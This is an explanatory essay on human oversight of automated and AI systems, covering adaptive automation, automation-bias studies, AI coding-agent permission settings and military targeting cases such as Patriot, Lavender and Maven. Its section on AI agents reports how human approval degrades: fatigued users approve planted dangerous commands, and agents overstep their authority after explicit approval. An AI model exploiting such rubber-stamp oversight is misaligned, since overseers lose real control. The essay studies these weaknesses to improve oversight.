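Many automated systems add work when people have the least time for it. If air traffic control changes the runway late in a descent, for example, the pilots have to reprogram the flight computer during their busiest few minutes. Asking an overloaded person to adjust the automation can add work in the same way. A system that adjusts itself saves them that work, but they may not notice which tasks are now theirs.

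Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore suggest that the first adaptive systems should ask permission to take over a task, or announce that they will do so unless the operator objects. They make an exception for some immediate safety responses, such as those that protect a vehicle's crew.

Switching at a single threshold can pass a task back and forth too often. If software takes over above 10 aircraft, for example, a controller whose count moves between 9 and 11 will keep losing the task and getting it back. Designers can avoid this with two thresholds, so that the software takes over at 12 aircraft and returns the task only when the count falls below 8.

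### Plans prepared in advance

Preparing the options beforehand is one way to make switching quicker for the person. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Christopher Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes such a system, based on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play with a word or two because the players already know the plan and decide for themselves how to carry out their parts. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) had described an early version for people controlling several vehicles at once.

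The person and the software share a model of the work that breaks each task into smaller ones, so the person can hand over a whole task or only part of it. For example, someone supervising four drones could tell the software to search a valley and let it plan all the routes. They could also plan one drone's route, forbid the others to fly over a village, and leave the rest to the software. Miller and Parasuraman treat a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions, not a single setting for the whole system, so the software might be free to choose a route but need consent to fire.

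Delegating tasks through preset plays suits urgent work because people do much of the thinking before the pressure starts. But a play works only in situations its designers foresaw, and someone who has misread the situation can quickly call the wrong play. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite preliminary evidence that delegating tasks in this way helps people supervise several vehicles, but say researchers still need to find out whether it helps under high workload and stress.

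### How long should a machine wait for a person?

A machine that passes a decision to a person may have to take it back if no answer comes. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe meeting this problem in their own office at the University of Southern California. Each member of their research group had a software assistant, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday had to decide whether to ask the user what to do and how long to wait for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

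The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to ask and when to act alone. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, which kept the user's colleagues waiting too. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply before Friday acted by itself. This worked better overall but led to some embarrassing failures. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the five minutes ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third followed a rule it had learned and delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

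Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, delay the meeting to gain time, ask again, and finally make the decision itself. To choose a sequence, it weighed how soon the user was likely to reply, how much better the user's decision would be, and how much harm waiting or rescheduling would do. Users took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device, so no single time limit could suit both.

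A simplified version of their model shows when the machine should stop waiting. Suppose replies arrive at an average rate of r per minute, the person's decision is worth D more than the machine's, and delay costs w(t) per minute after t minutes. If the cost of delay keeps rising, the machine should wait as long as:

rD > w(t)

The left side is the average benefit of waiting another minute, and the right side is the harm from waiting that minute. With r = 0.5, D = 10 and w(t) = t, the benefit is 5 per minute, so the machine should take over after five minutes. The next table shows what happens when delay becomes more harmful. Its last column gives the average loss from waiting for the person however long they take, compared with having the machine take over at the best time.

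| Cost of delay per minute | Machine takes over after | Chance that the person has replied by then | Average loss if the machine never takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 5 minutes | 92% | 0.3 |
| 2t | 2.5 minutes | 71% | 2.3 |
| 5t | 1 minute | 39% | 12 |

The person makes most of the decisions in the first row and fewer than half in the last, although the machine is no better at deciding. Pressure can also lower r, because busy people reply more slowly, and D, because hurried people make worse judgements. Either change makes the machine take over sooner. In an emergency, the operator could lose most of the decisions under a rule that everyone found reasonable in calm conditions.

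Scerri and colleagues let users reserve decisions by forbidding an assistant to take certain actions. In the first row of the table, reserving the decision loses very little. In the last row, it loses more than the person's better judgement gains, so it makes sense only if the table leaves out something important, such as a moral or legal reason for a person to decide.

A large enough D has much the same effect as reserving the decision for the person. If the person's decision were worth 100 more than the machine's instead of 10, the machine would wait ten minutes even in the most urgent case, and the person would almost always have replied by then. But designers have to estimate D in advance, mostly from ordinary cases. In an unfamiliar emergency, the machine may be much worse than they expected, and it will then take over too soon.

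Besides waiting for a person or acting on its own, the machine can sometimes gain time, as an air traffic controller does by telling a pilot to circle. In one version of Scerri and colleagues' model, this helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Extra time makes little difference if the person is unlikely to reply at all or is about to reply anyway.

They report that the new version of Friday made thousands of these choices over several months and consistently chose sensibly. That is encouraging, but a mistake about a meeting does much less harm than a mistake in air defence and is easier to correct.

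### Do people catch more errors when control shifts?

Hilburn and colleagues (1997) studied military air traffic controllers whose software for planning descents either stayed on all the time or came on only when traffic was heavy. The controllers had a lower workload, judged by their pupils and heart rates, when the software came on only in heavy traffic. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo take this as clear support for adaptive automation. The result supports the claim that adaptive automation lowers workload, but these measures don't show whether the controllers noticed bad descent plans.

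Parasuraman's team also tested switching based on performance. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. They worked under one of three arrangements:

- They identified all the targets in the drone's view themselves.
- Software took over target identification at a set point for everyone.
- Software took over only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

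After the switching point, people with either kind of automation noticed more changes on the map than people without it, and those with performance-based switching noticed the most. They were also the most aware of the threat from enemy units. Both kinds of automation reduced workload. Someone who notices changes on a map is better placed to question the software, but the researchers measured how well people did their other tasks, not how often they caught the target software's mistakes.

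In a simulated control task, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied what the automation did and how much of the time it was on. More time with automation mainly reduced workload and improved performance on a second task. The automation's role had more effect on performance in the main task and on awareness of the situation. Again, the measures mostly covered how well people coped with the work.

An older experiment is more relevant to effective control because it measured how many of the machine's failures people caught. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants do two flight tasks while an automated system managed the engines. Partway through, some participants did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before it was returned to the automation. They later noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had never done the task by hand. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley,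 Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites this experiment as evidence that changing the division of work is better than keeping it fixed.

Here, though, the benefit came from giving work back to the person, whereas systems that respond to workload take work away. A system could do both, returning tasks to people in quiet periods so that they stay familiar with the work, and taking tasks over in busy ones. A system that only responds to overload would not return tasks in this way, which is what improved error detection. None of these experiments compared switching by the person with switching by the system, so they don't show which is safer.

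### The cost of taking over again

A person who takes a task back from a machine needs time to find out what has been happening. Hawley and colleagues, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, describe evidence that people who have been out of active control are slower to notice an abnormal situation and to act on it. They may also lose skill over months or years because they rarely do the work by hand.

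Suppose a system hands over a decision 40 seconds before the deadline. If the operator needs 25 seconds to understand the situation and 10 seconds to carry out a response, they have only 5 seconds to choose one. Handing over 20 seconds earlier would give them 25 seconds to choose. An earlier handover can therefore help much more than a slightly faster interface, but the system has to detect early that it is in difficulty.

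Automation can hide the signs of trouble. A control system may keep correcting for a fault until it no longer can, and then a process that looked normal suddenly fails. Bainbridge pointed out this danger, and Hawley and colleagues draw on her work to argue that automatic systems should clearly signal when they are drifting towards failure. A grid operator, for instance, would want to know if the software was keeping the voltage steady only by making larger and larger corrections.

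Skilled people can recover their understanding faster and with less effort, which is one reason to keep practising manual work. Simulators help, but instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. Many of the first people to supervise an automated system had done the job by hand and could use that experience when the system failed, but their successors may have only ever supervised it.

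### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot crews could shift control by changing the system's mode. The crew did more of the work of an engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the computer conducted the engagement and the crew monitored it. Hawley and colleagues report that the automatic mode succeeded against Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. They also describe an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly aircraft, especially in 2003, and attribute these to the system misclassifying what it was tracking. In addition to the British Tornado, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot.

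Under the model of waiting, an automatic mode makes sense against a ballistic missile because the harm from delay grows very fast and a person can add little in the few seconds available. But someone first has to know that the object is a missile. If the computer mistakes a jet for a missile, the case looks urgent, so the computer is given more control and a person is less likely to correct the mistake.

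A wrong label can make a crew rush even if nobody changes the mode. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made that decision themselves, but the system had labelled the friendly jet as a weapon heading for their radar, so they believed they had about a minute to act. With a correct label, they would have had no reason to hurry. Designers could reduce this danger by making any shift of control depend on evidence separate from the label, such as the object's speed. Many aircraft fly far more slowly than a ballistic missile, though speed is less useful for telling a jet from an anti-radiation missile.

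The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire. In the simplified model, the machine's decision is equally good at any time, so the only reason to wait is that a person might reply. In the full model by Scerri and colleagues, decisions can improve as more information arrives, so waiting may help even if nobody replies. A Patriot display could have shown how long the battery could safely wait before firing. The danger would have remained, because waiting too long to fire at a real missile could have killed the crew.

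A choice of modes also helps only if people know when to use each one. Hawley and colleagues report that the boards of inquiry into the 2003 losses criticised Patriot training for practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Trainees learned facts about air defence and how to operate the controls, but had too little practice in using those facts to decide what to do in a particular situation. A crew trained to respond to a label with a set action will tend to do so in any mode.

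Hawley and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios, detailed feedback after each exercise, and enough time to develop expertise. Such training is more demanding than the simple practice and instructions that Parasuraman and Manzey found ineffective against overreliance. It may work better, but much of Hawley and colleagues' evidence comes from how people become expert in other fields.

### Adjusting the freedom of AI agents

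Users of AI agents can change how much freedom an agent has at any time, but many seem to choose a setting and leave it. Anthropic reports that approval-free sessions become more common as Claude Code users gain experience, and that 25 percent of all interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. This is still adjustable autonomy, but people adjust it over weeks or months as they get used to the agent, not from minute to minute as the risk changes.

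People's involvement also falls as the work gets harder. Anthropic looked at agents that other companies had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. It suggests two reasons: approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and experienced users may both give agents more freedom and set them harder tasks. The figures come from an AI model's classification of the activity, and some companies may review the work later in ways Anthropic can't see.

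The agent can also pass control back. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This could be a good use of people's attention, because they answer a specific question instead of watching every step. But an agent that confidently misunderstands its task won't stop to ask, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

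Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that how closely people supervised agents depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of an action and time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that, in 59 percent of answers about giving agents more autonomy, they asked for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible mistakes. Developers who found supervision more demanding were more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand. Neither study measured how many errors people caught.

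Reversibility is especially useful because it lets a person correct the machine's mistakes. A developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, so letting an agent edit files freely carries little risk. A missile crew can't undo a launch, which limits how far the experience of software developers applies to emergencies.

Some newer systems try to learn how much supervision each user wants. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions and feedback to choose whether to ask the developer or continue alone. Supervision can be stricter for some files or actions than for others, because a survey by the agent's designers found that developers want more control over some things than others.

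Software that learns from people's answers when to stop asking could remove many useless interruptions, but it could also turn a careless habit into a rule. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, people who had already seen 50 or more requests approved about 95 percent of those commands. Software that learned from those approvals might stop asking about such commands, and it would then get no further answers that could correct the mistake. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since people may approve out of fatigue.

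Having users write the rules may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Users' rules about consequences blocked fewer actions beyond the agent's authority than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. In most cases where the agent overstepped, a person had explicitly approved the action at the time.

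An organisation can instead set limits that neither the agent nor a user's past approvals can loosen. Claude Code's automatic reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside party. According to Anthropic, a user who wants such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Someone in a hurry can still do either, but has to do it deliberately and can't just click "approve" out of habit.

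## Do trained professionals in real operations behave as the experiments suggest?

Many of the experiments described so far used students or online volunteers, who had just learned an invented task and could do no real harm by getting it wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a typical example. Eighty undergraduates kept a marker on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that alerted them when a gauge or the map needed a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

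The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without an aid. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of these six instructions. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82 percent when it was 94 percent.

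Professionals know their work better than these students knew the gauges, and they may lose a patient or a career if they are wrong. Many also have some training in the aid's limits. But they may use the same aid for months, long enough to form habits, and they usually have other work waiting. It is hard to guess from experiments on volunteers which differences matter more.

### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

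*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
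|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but more than doubled accuracy when it was wrong. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product might make fewer errors. Radiologists would then have fewer chances to be misled, but they could also become less watchful, as participants in Rovira and colleagues' battlefield experiment did when advice was more reliable.

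Using an aid may also erode the expertise needed to check it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After they had used AI extensively, the share of unaided examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 percent. This comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. If AI use caused the drop, organisations that rely on experienced staff to catch an aid's errors may slowly lose that protection.

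### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

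Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those given recommendations with errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second.

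These averages understate the harm from each error, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so accuracy probably fell more among those who did.

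Physicians in the trial were still misled by wrong advice after taking the course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, because everyone could consult the model. The physicians made these mistakes even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than an emergency dispatcher or a missile crew has.

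Other kinds of training may work better. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people who encountered an aid's errors during training then relied on it less. In a flight simulation, people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the aid also did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias may therefore be too broad. However, people who rely on an aid less may also reject more of its good advice.

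Qazi's team later added help at the moment of decision, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

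This is one of the more promising results for professionals, because the trial tested a display of uncertainty on the people who would use it. But the trial did not test the general accuracy figure and the traffic light separately, so either could have produced the gain. A wrong diagnosis could also get a green light if the three models that rate it make the same mistake as the first model.

Doctors may rely on AI differently when the patients are real. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in working clinics, where some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers detected no difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot, which suggests that doctors were not just copying its assessments. But nobody had planted errors in the assessments, so we can't tell from this comparison how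 many wrong ones the doctors would have caught.

### Does accountability make people check?

Organisations often assume that people check decisions more carefully when they have to answer for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found some support for this in a flight simulation. According to Kupfer and colleagues, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

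Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did not find the same effect in professional pilots. They ran simulated flights in which pilots of highly automated aircraft could make omission and commission errors. Making some pilots more accountable than others did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who had their own sense of accountability did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling careless pilots that they are accountable would change little.

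Kupfer and colleagues tested a legal reminder like one an organisation might give. Their 93 participants, 90 percent of them full-time students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had at most ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening further pages.

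Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions only | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
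| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some measures of checking, including the number of detailed pages people opened for the first job. The reminder of responsibility did not significantly increase any of these measures, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible. Neither message significantly improved people's choices. People who read the warning still rated their own decisions significantly higher than people given only basic instructions did, so the extra checking may have reassured them more than it improved their choices.

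Participants who checked more tended to choose better applicants, whichever instructions they had. The warning may have added too little checking to improve their choices, or diligent people may be better at both checking and choosing. The task was also easy, with average scores above four out of five in every group, which left little room to improve. Professional recruiters with hundreds of applications might gain more from the warning, or might have no time to act on it.

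Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, where responsibility for accuracy helped. Kupfer's participants may simply not have taken a paragraph about data protection very seriously. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and immediate feedback made people more selective about a chatbot's advice, but accountability at work often comes months later, as an inquiry into a decision that went wrong.

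An aid may also weaken people's sense that the decision is theirs. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) raises this concern about military systems in particular. If aids do have this effect, an organisation that reminds staff of their responsibility is partly trying to restore a sense of ownership that the aid weakened.

### Dispatchers who missed arrests despite an alert

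The best evidence from real emergencies points to the opposite problem. When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise this from what the caller says, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software that listened to the call could help dispatchers in Copenhagen, who were nurses and paramedics handling real calls.

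The software estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest every second and raised an alert when that chance passed a threshold. For each flagged call, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. The main analysis covered 654 flagged calls that a national register later confirmed as cardiac arrests.

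| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 336 | 318 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognise it | 1.70 minutes | 1.72 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, since a rough calculation from the counts puts the effect on recognition between two percentage points worse and seven better. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, but the software could hardly have produced one that large because dispatchers already recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests without it.

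Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests that the software had flagged on their screens. When they did recognise an arrest, they would have done so about 20 seconds sooner by following the alert. Such underreliance can be as deadly as accepting a wrong "no threat" verdict, because the patient goes without compressions in both cases.

The dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, though. Fewer than 1 percent of the calls the software processed were cardiac arrests, and about 82 percent of the alerts in the trial were false, which is enough to make people discount even correct alerts. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software also gave no reason for an alert, so dispatchers could not see which part of the conversation had triggered it.

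If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised another 54 cardiac arrests and sent another 1,519 ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Copenhagen's total would have risen by only 2.7 percent, and that increase might be well worth it if ambulances are available. But when every crew is busy, an unnecessary trip could delay help for someone else.

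Blomberg and colleagues suggest more training for dispatchers and fewer false alerts. The trial gives some reason to think that reducing false alerts would matter more, because more training might persuade dispatchers to obey alerts without helping them tell which ones are true. Dispatchers might be able to tell within seconds if the alert showed the caller's words or prompted them to ask about the patient's breathing.

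The software missed about 15 percent of cardiac arrests, but the trial compared only calls that the software had flagged. The trial therefore can't show whether dispatchers, like Skitka's students, became less alert when the software flagged nothing.

Doctors can underuse a language model too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a model while others had only their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access therefore gained little of what it could have offered, either because they rejected good answers or because they did not ask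 for them effectively.

Trained professionals therefore sometimes accept bad advice and sometimes ignore good advice. The physicians in Qazi's study received fluent recommendations that were usually right unless researchers had altered them, while the Copenhagen dispatchers received unexplained alerts that were usually wrong. A design that makes people warier might have helped the physicians but led the dispatchers to miss even more cardiac arrests.

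### The military's case for speed

No comparable public trial of military targeting exists, and the evidence comes mostly from journalists, unnamed officials and testimony. Armed forces want AI partly because it shortens the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A commentary in War on the Rocks sets out the usual argument that a military slower than its adversaries risks defeat. Speed can also protect people, for instance by helping a crew deal with incoming drones and missiles in the right order.

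The Pentagon says that people still make the decisions. Its Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Gupta (2026) reports in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that the head of US Central Command has also said "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. But the directive mainly covers weapons, whereas targeting software proposes targets for people to attack.

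Witnesses told a congressional human rights commission on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, according to Military Times. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cautioned against blaming AI for every problem. He said that if commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable, the software is working within a limit that people set.

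### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly identified suspected Hamas members as targets early in the Gaza war. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) summarises an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, which found that military personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, allegedly despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

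The Israeli military disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants and describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The 20-second reviews and the error rate therefore remain allegations, though they are detailed and come from people who said they had used the system.

If the account is accurate, the reviewers had formal authority but very little effective control. Checking that each target was a man would catch some cases in which the system had pointed to a woman, but none in which it had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter. Giving the reviewers two minutes for the same check would not have helped. They needed evidence about whether the man belonged to Hamas, preferably from a source the software had not used.

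Nobody outside the military knows how many of Lavender's wrong targets the reviewers rejected. The public reports also don't separate civilians killed because Lavender misidentified them from those killed because they were near an intended target. A better review of Lavender's identifications might have saved the misidentified civilians, but protecting the bystanders would also have required different rules about how much harm to civilians was acceptable.

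### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the US and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Military Times reports that US military investigators thought US forces had probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by mid-September.

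The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. Gupta cites a *Washington Post* report that the school was on a US target list, and that a preliminary Pentagon review pointed to an intelligence error about the location.

US forces were using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. According to the *Post*, it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Whether it suggested the school is still unknown. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against assuming it had, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years.

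Much of the argument is now about the pace of the campaign. US forces reportedly hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which the *War on the Rocks* commentary converts to about 86 seconds per decision. That figure is a day divided by 1,000, so it matches the actual review time only if one team made every decision in turn and did no work beforehand. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target. Neither the number of reviewers nor the time they took is public.

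Lack of time on the day of the strike may not have been the main problem. If the site had been on target lists for years, people had years to notice that part of the base had become a school. An officer reviewing the strike may have seen a label that had been accurate a decade earlier. The Patriot crew also saw a wrong label, though theirs was wrong from the start. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the label and check recent images or the school's website. A fast campaign makes such checks less likely, because officers have many other targets to approve and old entries look as reliable as new ones.

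According to Keating, *Bloomberg* reported in September that Palantir had changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This second review could catch outdated information if the system compares it with newer sources, and it takes none of the officer's time. But no published test shows how often the review works. The change also doesn't prove that Maven caused the strike, since a company might add such a check after a disaster like this even if people had put the school on the list.

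### A false report about a Chinese ship

A third case involves intelligence analysis. Keating describes a CNN report of 18 September 2026 that during the Iran war the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Officials believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme because of an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources said military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source thought it had almost started a war.

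Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, and that may be right, but CNN's account does not explain how the analyst used the AI. The analyst could have accepted an invented claim without checking it, misread an accurate answer, or asked the AI to work from false information. Only the first is clearly overreliance. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts already left out their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the source.

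The error also got a long way through the military before anyone caught it. Each person who received the report may have thought it was an analyst's finding, not knowing that an AI had contributed. This is a harder problem than a wrong answer on the analyst's screen, because a commander several steps away has no confidence figure, list of alternatives or evidence to inspect. Someone eventually stopped the boarding, but it is not public whether this was due to a routine check or luck.

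### What cases without a comparison can show

These cases show that human review doesn't always stop a wrong target or report, but not how often people catch such errors. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 targets in a day, and one is a school. An outsider would see the same disaster whether the software had proposed 21 wrong targets and the reviewers had rejected the other 20, or the school was the only wrong target. The reviewers would have caught 95 percent of the software's errors in the first case and none in the second.

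The cases also don't show whether people would have done better without AI. Human analysts make serious mistakes too, and the target list for Minab may have been wrong long before Maven existed. The public also hears more about errors that kill people than about errors that a reviewer corrects. In the best-known success, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. He was right, but his decision is weak evidence of what most officers would do with the same warning.

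Few of the designs that researchers have tested appear in the public accounts. The accounts describe human approval and Maven's ranking of targets, but not a confidence figure for each target, a list of competing explanations or a requirement to judge before seeing the software's suggestion. Classified systems may include some of these designs. Since there is no sign that anyone was using them in these cases, the cases are weak evidence against them.

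Better evidence would require militaries to record their use of AI and its errors. Feldstein told Congress that the Pentagon should check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require. Mysyshyn called for tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system.

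The Pentagon has lost some of its means of doing this. In May 2026, its inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, funding for the programme's data system had ended, and a senior committee overseeing the work had stopped meeting, according to Military Times. Without records of what the software proposed and what people rejected, even the military may not know whether its officers are correcting the software or just approving its suggestions.
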